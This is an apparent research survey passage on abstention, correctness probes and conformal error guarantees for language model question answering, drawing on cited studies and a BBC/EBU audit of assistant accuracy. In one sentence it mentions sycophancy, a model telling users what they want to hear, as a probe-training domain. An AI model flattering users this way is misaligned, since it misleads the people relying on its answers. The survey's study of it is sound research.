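To compare the two approaches fairly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the selector's threshold so that it answered as many questions as the trained model. They then split the risk at coverage $c$ into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

The initial risk $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong. The equation is exact because the trained model can remove an original error only by correcting it or abstaining.

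Take an initial risk of 0.4, a coverage of 0.7, no accuracy gain, and 80% of abstentions well placed:

$$r = \frac{0.4}{0.7} - 0 - \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 0.8 \approx 0.23$$

If the model answered all 1,000 questions, it would get 400 wrong. It abstains on 300, including 240 that it would have gotten wrong. The remaining 160 errors are among the 700 questions it answers, an error rate of 22.9%. Abstaining on 300 questions at random would leave the error rate at 40%, while abstaining only on questions it would get wrong would lower the rate to 14.3%.

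If training also raises answering ability by 5 points, the risk falls to 17.9%. To achieve the same by abstaining better, the share of well-placed abstentions would have to rise from 80% to almost 92%. Answering ability matters more as coverage rises, because there are fewer abstentions to improve. At 90% coverage, a 5-point gain in answering ability lowers risk as much as a 45-point gain in distinguishing ability.

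The next table averages the two abilities over three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) and three datasets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). The models answered from memory, without a passage.

| Method | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Selector, answer probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Selector, P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Selector, semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
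| TruthRL (reward of 0 for abstaining) | 84.3% | 5.1% |

TruthRL appears to have learned a good deal about when to abstain when compared with the weakest selector, but this advantage disappears against semantic entropy, and its remaining advantage comes from answering better. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, whose initial risk and coverage were close to those in the worked example, risk was 22.1% with semantic entropy and 16.2% with TruthRL. This 5.9-point difference is close to TruthRL's answering ability there, which was 6.1 points.

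### Training for accuracy first

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and leave abstention to a selector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this two-stage method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They compared it with TruthRL and two other abstention training methods. R-Tuning trains a model to say with each answer whether it is sure, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. The table gives each method's average risk with a probe as the selector. All methods in a row have the same coverage.

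| Abstention training | Its risk | Original model with selector | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (reward of 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Two of the three methods do worse than a selector on the unmodified model. TruthRL does better than that selector, but TAPS does better still. Across the three TruthRL rewards, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points lower and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

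That lead comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. TAPS was ahead by about 5 points on that model and 0.3 points behind on the other two. These results show that TAPS matches abstention training while leaving coverage adjustable, but they give little reason to expect lower risk on every model.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points everywhere, but in Llama-3.1-8B it often made answer probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted on the retrained model was affected much less. So a developer who updates the language model should also refit the selector, which requires newly marked answers.

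A second study provides better support for training the model itself. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Their measure weights both choices equally and has a maximum of 1. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 0.85 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.71 for a separate probe that read only the question.

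The gap narrows when the selector can use answers. In another run of the same test, the trained model scored 0.80, and agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78. Training seems most useful when a system must decide before generating an answer, whereas the selectors in the TAPS experiment judged finished answers.

Models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned to output only the decision kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it. The main tests used the same domains as the training, so the estimator had seen the target domain. Yang and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to the unfamiliar settings they tried.

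### A selector moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared the selector for Qwen3-14B, which did well on TriviaQA but not on NQ-Open, with four versions of reinforcement learning that trained the model itself to abstain. All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The score below is in points per 100 questions. Under the paper's rule, a right answer scores $1-\tau$ and a wrong one scores $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the required confidence, and the results are averaged over $\tau$ values of 0.65 and 0.85.

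| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with $\tau$ in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| P(True), rescaled | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

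No method had seen marked answers from NQ-Open, and none beat a score of zero there.

The selector's higher coverage on TriviaQA came almost entirely from the stricter setting, a $\tau$ of 0.85. There, P(True) accepted 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector accepted 21% with a risk of 11.3%. At 0.65, the selector answered about as many questions as rescaled P(True), but with a risk of 16.2% instead of 23.0%. Refitting P(True) on the selector's training labels changed nothing, so the gain came from what the selector learned to recognise in questions and answers.

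The selector's ranking of answers transferred to NQ-Open better than its calibration did. Its AUROC was 0.787, down from 0.852 on TriviaQA but above the 0.648 for P(True). But when the rule required 65% confidence, only 54% of the accepted answers were correct, and at 85% only 66% were. Recalibrating on a small graded sample from NQ-Open might have corrected this. Part of the shortfall also came from the grading, since after human review the selector's score was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

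Reinforcement learning gave unstable results, and the ranking of its four versions changed with the random seed. One difficulty is that the method scores each sampled response by subtracting the other samples' average reward from its own. If every sample is an answer, $\tau$ lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out, so the model learns nothing about the penalty for a mistake. Raising the requested confidence from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about 2 points. The reward had similarly made little difference to TruthRL. The comparison with the selector was uneven because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from 504.

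### Confidence learned from mathematics alone

A model can also state its confidence in words. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested how well this ability generalizes to new domains. They trained two models to give one probability before reasoning and another after answering. The first probability is trained to match the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem, and the second to predict whether the particular answer is correct. All the training problems were mathematical, so this training did not cover the domains of the three outside tests. Among these tests, GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that these models almost always get wrong.

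The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model's second estimate, before and after this training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
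| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

Calibration improved on every test, but on GPQA the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Calibration improved there only because the model stated lower confidence. The 30-billion-parameter model's confidence did separate them better, and its AUROC on GPQA rose from 0.626 to 0.731.

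SimpleQA is the extreme case. A calibration error of 0.296 at 5% accuracy suggests an average stated confidence of about 35%. The Brier score was 0.163, while a model that assigned 5% confidence to every answer would have scored a better 0.048. Even with perfect calibration, an AUROC of 0.67 would be too low for selective answering to work well. A threshold that keeps half of the right answers would also keep roughly a quarter of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers outnumber right ones by 19 to 1, only about 9% of the answers shown would be right. The larger model had nearly the same AUROC, 0.673, and a worse calibration error of 0.399. A system should abstain on nearly all questions like these.

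### Do correctness probes transfer?

A probe trained on one dataset often fails on another, although training on several datasets helps. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three datasets of science, common-sense and fact-checking questions. They also trained probes on several datasets at once, leaving out the one used for testing. The table gives AUROCs for five of their eight models.

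| Model | TruthfulQA itself | New datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | New datasets, trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Probes fitted on each of the new datasets worked well, so the information was present in them. On HaluEval, another collection of right and wrong answers, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, but probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The direction that separates right from wrong answers differs between datasets. A probe trained on several datasets has to find a direction that works for all of them, and that direction is more likely to work on a new one. This probably also explains why Kadavath and colleagues' predictor did better on GSM8K after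 more varied training.

Other tests mostly agree that a probe loses much of its value on data it has not seen:

- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes classifiers that read selected neurons in five models. Their average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 when the target area was new.
- *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that probes moved to tasks needing different skills, such as judging the sentiment of a text, did no better than the model's output probabilities.
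- *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) moved detectors from SQuAD to RAGTruth, a set of marked responses that language models wrote from supplied documents. Performance dropped substantially, and no method transferred consistently.

The last of these is the closest to machine reading, since the model works from a text in both datasets. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), the main exception, also involves supplied texts. It reports that a probe for statements the source text does not support lost very little accuracy on a news dataset it had not seen. The two results are compatible because news articles resemble one another far more than SQuAD's questions resemble the responses in RAGTruth.

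Truthfulness probes can fail under domain shift even in a large model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of true and false statements, but probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on those statements. A probe trained on all the domains worked on each of them, but this does not test transfer to an unseen domain.

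A developer can also miss the problem by testing only on familiar data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers of a model separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly, but got nearly every case backwards when the same kind of statement contained a "not". Probes on middle layers worked on both kinds. Testing only on the simple statements would not have revealed this difference between the layers.

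A probe may also be accurate because it picks up features of the question, such as its topic or a recent date, that predict errors even without access to the model's internal state. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that received only the question's words, length, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting right answers, a difference within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA.

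Llama's probes also kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when they were moved without refitting between Kazei's own questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The advantage collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Size is probably not the reason, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better than the smaller one. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, a step that the reports on the other two models do not describe. If that training is the cause, teaching a model to abstain might also make its errors easier for a separate probe to detect, but nobody has yet compared the same model with and without the training.

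## Can an error rate be guaranteed when the questions change?

A developer can guarantee an error rate for new questions only if they know something about those questions. A developer can choose a threshold that keeps the share of wrong answers below a set limit with 95% confidence, but the proof assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the ones used to choose the threshold. Methods that relax this assumption need other information, such as marked answers from the new domain or an estimate of how common each kind of question has become.

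Coverage at 80% accuracy hides this problem because researchers choose the threshold using the test answers. A deployed system has to use a threshold chosen earlier, on other questions.

### Setting a threshold in advance

The developer starts with a calibration set, a sample of marked questions that neither the base model nor the calibrator has trained on. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the answers that pass and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate alone is unreliable because a small sample can contain few errors by luck.

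Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, replace the observed rate with an upper confidence bound. One of their two options is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ wrong answers among $n$, it is the rate $U$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true rate is $U$, and $\delta$ is the chance of a false guarantee that the developer is willing to accept, often 5%. With no errors, the equation reduces to $U = 1-\delta^{1/n}$, which gives 10.1% for 28 answers and 9.8% for 29. Certifying a rate below 10% at 95% confidence therefore takes at least 29 answers without an error. One error raises that minimum to 46 answers, and two raise it to 61. The other option, based on Hoeffding's inequality, has a simpler formula but needs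 150 answers without an error.

The next table shows an invented calibration set of 200 questions with a limit of 10%.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Upper bound, corrected for four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| 0.6 | 160 | 14 | 8.8% | 13.3% | 15.1% |

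All four observed rates are under 10%, but the bound rules out 0.6. There is a further complication. A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the most lenient one gives luck several chances. Dong and Shinnou's proof handles this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which leaves only 0.8. (Their printed algorithm omits the division and would choose 0.7.)

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the division by using a method called Learn then Test, which tests the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, so in this example the method validly reaches 0.7 and the system answers 120 questions instead of 80. But the strictest threshold often accepts very few answers. If only 20 answers had passed 0.9, all of them right, the bound would have been 13.9%, the method would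 have stopped there, and the system would have abstained on every question.

This step is needed even when a score ranks answers well. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that good ranking does not guarantee any particular error rate among the answers a threshold accepts.

Guarantees about error can limit different quantities. Some methods limit the probability of releasing a wrong answer across all questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes this from the error rate among the answers released. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 20 and gets 5 wrong. It released a wrong answer to 5% of the questions, but a quarter of the answers that users saw were wrong. Conformal prediction instead guarantees that a set of possible answers contains the right one with, say, 90%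 probability. Conformal risk control extends this guarantee to other kinds of loss, though some researchers also use the name for the threshold procedure described above.

### What happens when the mixture changes

All these guarantees require the calibration questions and the users' questions to be exchangeable, which roughly means that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. This holds if all the questions are drawn independently from one distribution, the condition used in the Clopper–Pearson argument.

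An accuracy guarantee can fail in deployment if the questions differ from the calibration data. The 2020 base model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions. A developer could use several thousand SQuAD questions to certify 80% accuracy without abstention. On the even mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, the same system would be right only 60% of the time.

Calibrating on a mixture helps only while the mixture stays the same. The threshold that gave MaxProb about 80% accuracy on the even mixture accepted 59% of the SQuAD questions, with 92% accuracy, and 37% of the unfamiliar ones, with 58% accuracy. Suppose these four figures stay fixed while the share of unfamiliar questions, $s$, changes. Accuracy is then

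$$\text{accuracy}(s) = \frac{(1-s)\times 0.594 \times 0.925 + s\times 0.371\times 0.580}{(1-s)\times 0.594 + s\times 0.371}$$

| Share of unfamiliar questions | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 92% |
| 20% | 55% | 88% |
| 50% | 48% | 79% |
| 80% | 42% | 68% |
| 100% | 37% | 58% |

The even mixture gives 79% rather than 80% because the published figures are averages over several datasets. If the share of unfamiliar questions rises from 50% to 80%, nearly a third of the answers are wrong, even though the model, the threshold and both kinds of question stay the same. The calibrator gives little protection, since by the same calculation from Kamath and colleagues' figures, accuracy would still fall from about 80% to about 70%.

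The developer could restore 80% accuracy by raising the threshold. The MaxProb threshold that gave 90% accuracy on the even mixture would give almost exactly 80% on the new one, but coverage would be only 17%.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on each kind of question, so a threshold meets the target under every mixture only if it meets the target on each kind separately. Even the stricter MaxProb threshold gave only 71% accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

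### A guarantee for each group

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues measured how often a guarantee fails when the mixture of questions changes. They gave three open models the 1,172 multiple-choice questions of ARC Challenge, a science test, and set a limit of 10% errors at 95% confidence. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the questions into a calibration half and a test half.

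Even with no change in the mixture, the standard method exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the promised 5%. The paper attributes this to the small calibration set, but a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a sample of any size. A more likely cause is that the method tested 100 thresholds without dividing $\delta$ among them. Each trial also measured the error rate on only about 586 test questions, so chance alone would push some results over the limit.

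Salem and colleagues then calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, and tested on a mixture that was half hard and only 17% easy. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which the threshold also uses. This could exaggerate the problem, so they repeated the test using a different model's confidence to define difficulty. The table gives the share of trials that exceeded the limit.

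| Model | One threshold | One threshold, difficulty judged by another model | Separate threshold for each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 31% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 39% | 11% |

The breaches were frequent but mostly small. In the 47% case, the average error rate was 9.9%, just inside the limit. The error rate was higher when the questions changed more. When the team calibrated Qwen3-4B only on easy questions and tested it only on hard ones, with difficulty judged by another model, 23.3% of its answers were wrong.

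Separate thresholds solve most of the problem, but some groups are too small to certify, and the chance that at least one guarantee is false grows with the number of groups. Salem and colleagues therefore arrange the groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. They also divide $\delta$ by the number of groups. If $\delta$ is 5% and there are five groups, each gets 1%, and certifying a 10% error limit for a group requires at least 44 answers without an error.

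The system first checks each answer against the threshold of the question's most specific certified group. If the answer fails, the system tries the next broader group, and it abstains if the answer fails every threshold. The system therefore applies a broad group's threshold mainly to the harder questions whose answers failed the subgroups' thresholds, so the developer calibrates it on those questions alone.

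This protection greatly reduces coverage. For Qwen3-4B, coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 69.5% to 47.5%. Neither model exceeded the overall limit in any trial. Gemma-3-4B's coverage fell from 29.4% to 8.4%, and it exceeded the limit in 3% of trials.

Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tuned a single threshold to match the hierarchy's coverage, it protected the worst-off group about as well as the hierarchy did in five of six comparisons. The hierarchy's practical advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage automatically, while the single threshold could match it only because the team already knew what coverage to aim for.

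To use this method, a developer needs marked answers from every group and a way to assign each new question to a group. These are enough if known groups become more or less common, but the method doesn't help with the unknown OOD questions in the 2020 experiment, which are by definition missing from the calibration set.

### Moving a threshold to another dataset

Salem and colleagues also calibrated thresholds for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, and tested them on ARC with varying numbers of marked ARC questions. The table gives coverage.

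| Calibration data | No ARC questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 70.4% |
| Both | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 41.7% |

Twenty-five questions are too few to certify a 10% error limit, which requires 29 accepted answers even if all are right. By 100 questions, using the new data alone works better than combining them with the MMLU-Pro data, presumably because the model's many errors on MMLU-Pro keep the combined threshold too strict. The results for this test include coverage but not error rates, so they don't show whether the MMLU-Pro threshold kept errors on ARC below 10%. For the other two models, that threshold accepted no ARC answers.

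Coverage was zero when Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from NQ-Open to TriviaQA. It was also zero when they calibrated on 500 marked TriviaQA questions and used nothing from NQ-Open. They conclude that the two datasets' confidence scores are too different for a threshold to carry over, but that cannot explain the second result. More likely, these small models made too many mistakes on TriviaQA even when their confidence scores were high.

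A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the prompt changes. When the team changed Qwen3-4B's prompt to ask for reasoning, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced this to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. The same change lowered the error rate for the other two models.

Marking errors matter too, though on ARC they made the system abstain more often. Randomly flipping 5% of the calibration marks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. Exact match, which often marks good answers as wrong, would probably have a similar effect on a reading system.

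### Reweighting the old questions

If the developer has no marked answers from the new domain, the old ones may still be usable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to adapt conformal prediction by giving each calibration example a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The weight is the density ratio between the new and old distributions, so an input that has become twice as common counts double.

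The mixture example shows how this works. If the share of unfamiliar questions rises from 50% to 80%, each unfamiliar calibration question gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each familiar one gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Out of 1,000 calibration questions, half of each kind, MaxProb's threshold accepts about 297 familiar ones, with 22 errors, and 185 unfamiliar ones, with 78 errors. The weighted error rate is

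$$\frac{0.4\times 22 + 1.6\times 78}{0.4\times 297 + 1.6\times 185} \approx 32\%$$

This matches the 68% accuracy calculated earlier, and the developer could have found it without marking any new answers. However, the 2019 proof covers prediction sets, not the error rate among accepted answers. Weighted errors are also not a simple count, so the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply and the developer needs a different bound.

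The method relies on three conditions. First, the chance that an answer is right, given the input, must stay the same when the inputs change (covariate shift). Second, as Barber, Candès and colleagues stress in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the developer must know the ratio or approximate it well. Third, the old distribution must include every kind of input that can occur in the new one (*JAWS*, 2022).

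Reading systems can violate all three conditions. Datasets mark answers differently, so the same answer might count as right in one and wrong in another. A developer can estimate the ratio from unmarked new questions, but Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated this on an example with few variables, and text has far more. Violating the last condition is the most serious problem, because reweighting SQuAD's questions cannot produce *Jeopardy!* clues.

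Even if the calibration set contains some of the new kind of question, it may contain too few. Suppose unfamiliar questions make up 1% of the calibration set but 80% of the questions users ask. Each unfamiliar question in the calibration set then has a weight of 80. A common rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted questions a sample is worth by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. Here, 1,000 calibration questions are worth about 16.

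Other methods need less precise knowledge. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses weights that the developer fixes in advance, for example to give recent questions more influence. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how different the new questions are, which the developer usually doesn't know. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes results for shifts of limited size, but a developer needs a trustworthy upper limit on the shift to rely on them. In the mixture example, knowing that unfamiliar questions will never exceed 80% would be enough.

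### Estimating an unknown mixture

A developer may know all the kinds of question users ask but not how common each will be. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a domain classifier to estimate this. For each new input, it gives a probability $\hat\lambda_k$ that the input comes from domain $k$. The method then picks the smallest threshold $q$ for which

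$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1} \geq 1-\alpha$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of calibration examples from domain $k$, $m_k(q)$ is how many of them score $q$ or less, and $\alpha$ is the permitted error. An input that appears to come from a hard domain therefore gets a threshold based mostly on that domain's examples. As in Tibshirani's method, the threshold determines which possible answers go into a prediction set.

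Another version averages the classifier's estimates over a batch of new inputs and uses one threshold for them all. Its guarantee needs a weaker assumption, that the classifier's probabilities are right on average for the new mixture. In a test on 100 mixtures of photographs from 26 domains, both versions kept the true label in the set at the intended rate of 95%, but the ordinary method fell short on some mixtures.

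Both versions need marked examples from every domain, and every new input must belong to one of those domains. A third version needs no domain labels. It compares embeddings and gives more weight to the calibration examples most similar to the new input, but Wang and colleagues offer no proof for it. When they tested it on Llama-3-8B with a changing mixture of TriviaQA and school maths problems, its results stayed closer to the target than the ordinary method's.

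The target in that test was the share of wrong answers that the system catches, which is different from risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong. Suppose a system always catches 90% of its wrong answers and shows half of its right ones. If the base model's error rate rises from 20% to 80%, the risk rises from about 5% to about 44%.

### Questions that keep changing

*SHIFT-JEV*, from October 2026, deals with a system whose inputs change repeatedly. Its language model chooses from a list of options, such as the possible reasons for a customer's message. Saeed and colleagues trained a risk score on familiar data and two outside datasets. The outside datasets play much the same role as the known OOD data in the 2020 experiment.

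They then tested nine shifted environments with three training runs each, 27 tests in all, and counted how often more than 10% of the answers were wrong.

| Rule for answering | Breaches, Qwen3-0.6B | Coverage | Breaches, Qwen3-4B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Conformal set with only one option in it | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
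| Full system, with thresholds for different conditions | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Stricter of two thresholds for every input | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

With the same certification procedure, the smaller model broke the limit three times as often with MaxProb as with the learned score, partly because MaxProb had higher coverage. The rule in the last row uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar data and the other on the outside datasets. It had the fewest breaches, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. At a stricter limit of 5%, the full system had no breaches only because it answered almost nothing.

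The full system also monitors its inputs and outputs for signs of change. After an alarm, it uses the stricter threshold until marked answers from the new conditions arrive. When only the frequency of each correct option changed, detectors based on confidence or embeddings almost never raised an alarm. But a test that compared how often the model predicted each option with how often it usually does caught 95% to 99% of these shifts, after about 36 inputs.

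Even when the system detects a change, the stricter threshold may not keep errors within the limit. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share of simulated streams that broke the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a shift the system has not seen, so they report only how often the limit was broken there.

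Once marked answers are available, the developer can retrain the model and certify a threshold for the new conditions. Saeed and colleagues used 160 marked examples per domain for certification, with mixed results. On a set of customer requests, the smaller model answered 44.5% of the inputs and got 4.5% of those wrong. On financial news, it answered only 5 of 400 inputs and got 2 wrong.

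## What harm does abstaining prevent, and what harm can it cause?

Abstaining prevents harm when the answer would have been wrong and someone would have believed it, but it causes harm when it withholds a right answer. The people most harmed by this can be those the system already serves worst. Whether abstaining does more good than harm depends largely on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with how useful a right one would be.

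### From costs to a threshold

The earlier test of when to refuse every unfamiliar question also gives a threshold for a single answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and an abstention is worth nothing, answering pays on average when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. If a mistake does one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%.

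At a MaxProb of 0.6, Kamath and colleagues' SQuAD model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on questions from other datasets.

| Question | Chance of a right answer | Average gain from answering |
|---|---|---|
| Either one, if the score were accurate | 60% | 0 |
| Familiar | 80% | +0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | 45% | −0.38 |

The familiar question is well worth answering and the unfamiliar one is not, although both appear to be exactly at the break-even point. A system that answered equal numbers of both would gain only 0.06 per question, whereas one that answered the familiar ones and abstained on the rest would gain 0.25.

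This threshold is Chow's rule with the harms of wrong answers and abstentions made explicit. The rule requires the true probability that an answer is correct, which MaxProb overstates on unfamiliar questions.

Abstaining is also seldom worth exactly nothing. If $v$ is its value to the user, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{\lambda + v}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose the user badly needs an answer and has nowhere else to look, so $v$ is −0.5. With $\lambda$ still at 1.5, the threshold drops to 40%. The system should then answer even the unfamiliar question, because an average loss of 0.38 is better than a certain loss of 0.5. If a competent person takes over when the system abstains, and $v$ is 0.4, the threshold rises to 76%.

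### Wrong answers in everyday use

The best recent evidence on deployed systems comes from news. For the BBC and European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%.

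Some of the errors were about the law. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither forbids nor permits it. Gemini stated that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK, but the ban covered only their sale and supply. Other answers were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope a month after his death, although Copilot's answer included the date he died.

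The error rate depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If every such problem counted as a wrong answer, the earthquake question would be worth answering only if a wrong answer did less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer did good. For the World Cup question, the limit would be about 10 times. The same assistant could reasonably answer the World Cup question and abstain on the earthquake question.

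It is unclear whether refusing more often would have made the assistants more accurate overall. The BBC/EBU study cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025 and linked this to a rise in false claims. But in the BBC's own two rounds of testing, refusals fell from 13 to one while the share of answers with significant accuracy problems also fell, from 31% to 25%. The assistants changed in other ways between the rounds, so neither comparison isolates the effect of refusing less.

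These results come from mid-2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports more recent, milder results. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and found reliable answers to many of the 22 questions it analysed. But several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead people about their rights.

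In medicine, a wrong answer can also bias the expert who is supposed to catch mistakes before making a decision. Kamath's thesis gives the example of a model that reads medical reports to help diagnose a disease. The model might learn from reports by doctors in one region and then give a wrong output on a report from another. Abstaining on that report would avoid biasing the expert.

### Why users miss the errors

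A wrong answer does little damage if the user checks it, but many people don't. In BBC research published alongside the news study, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The share of people who use chatbots for news is also growing. It was 10% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey (Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*), up from about 7% a year earlier.

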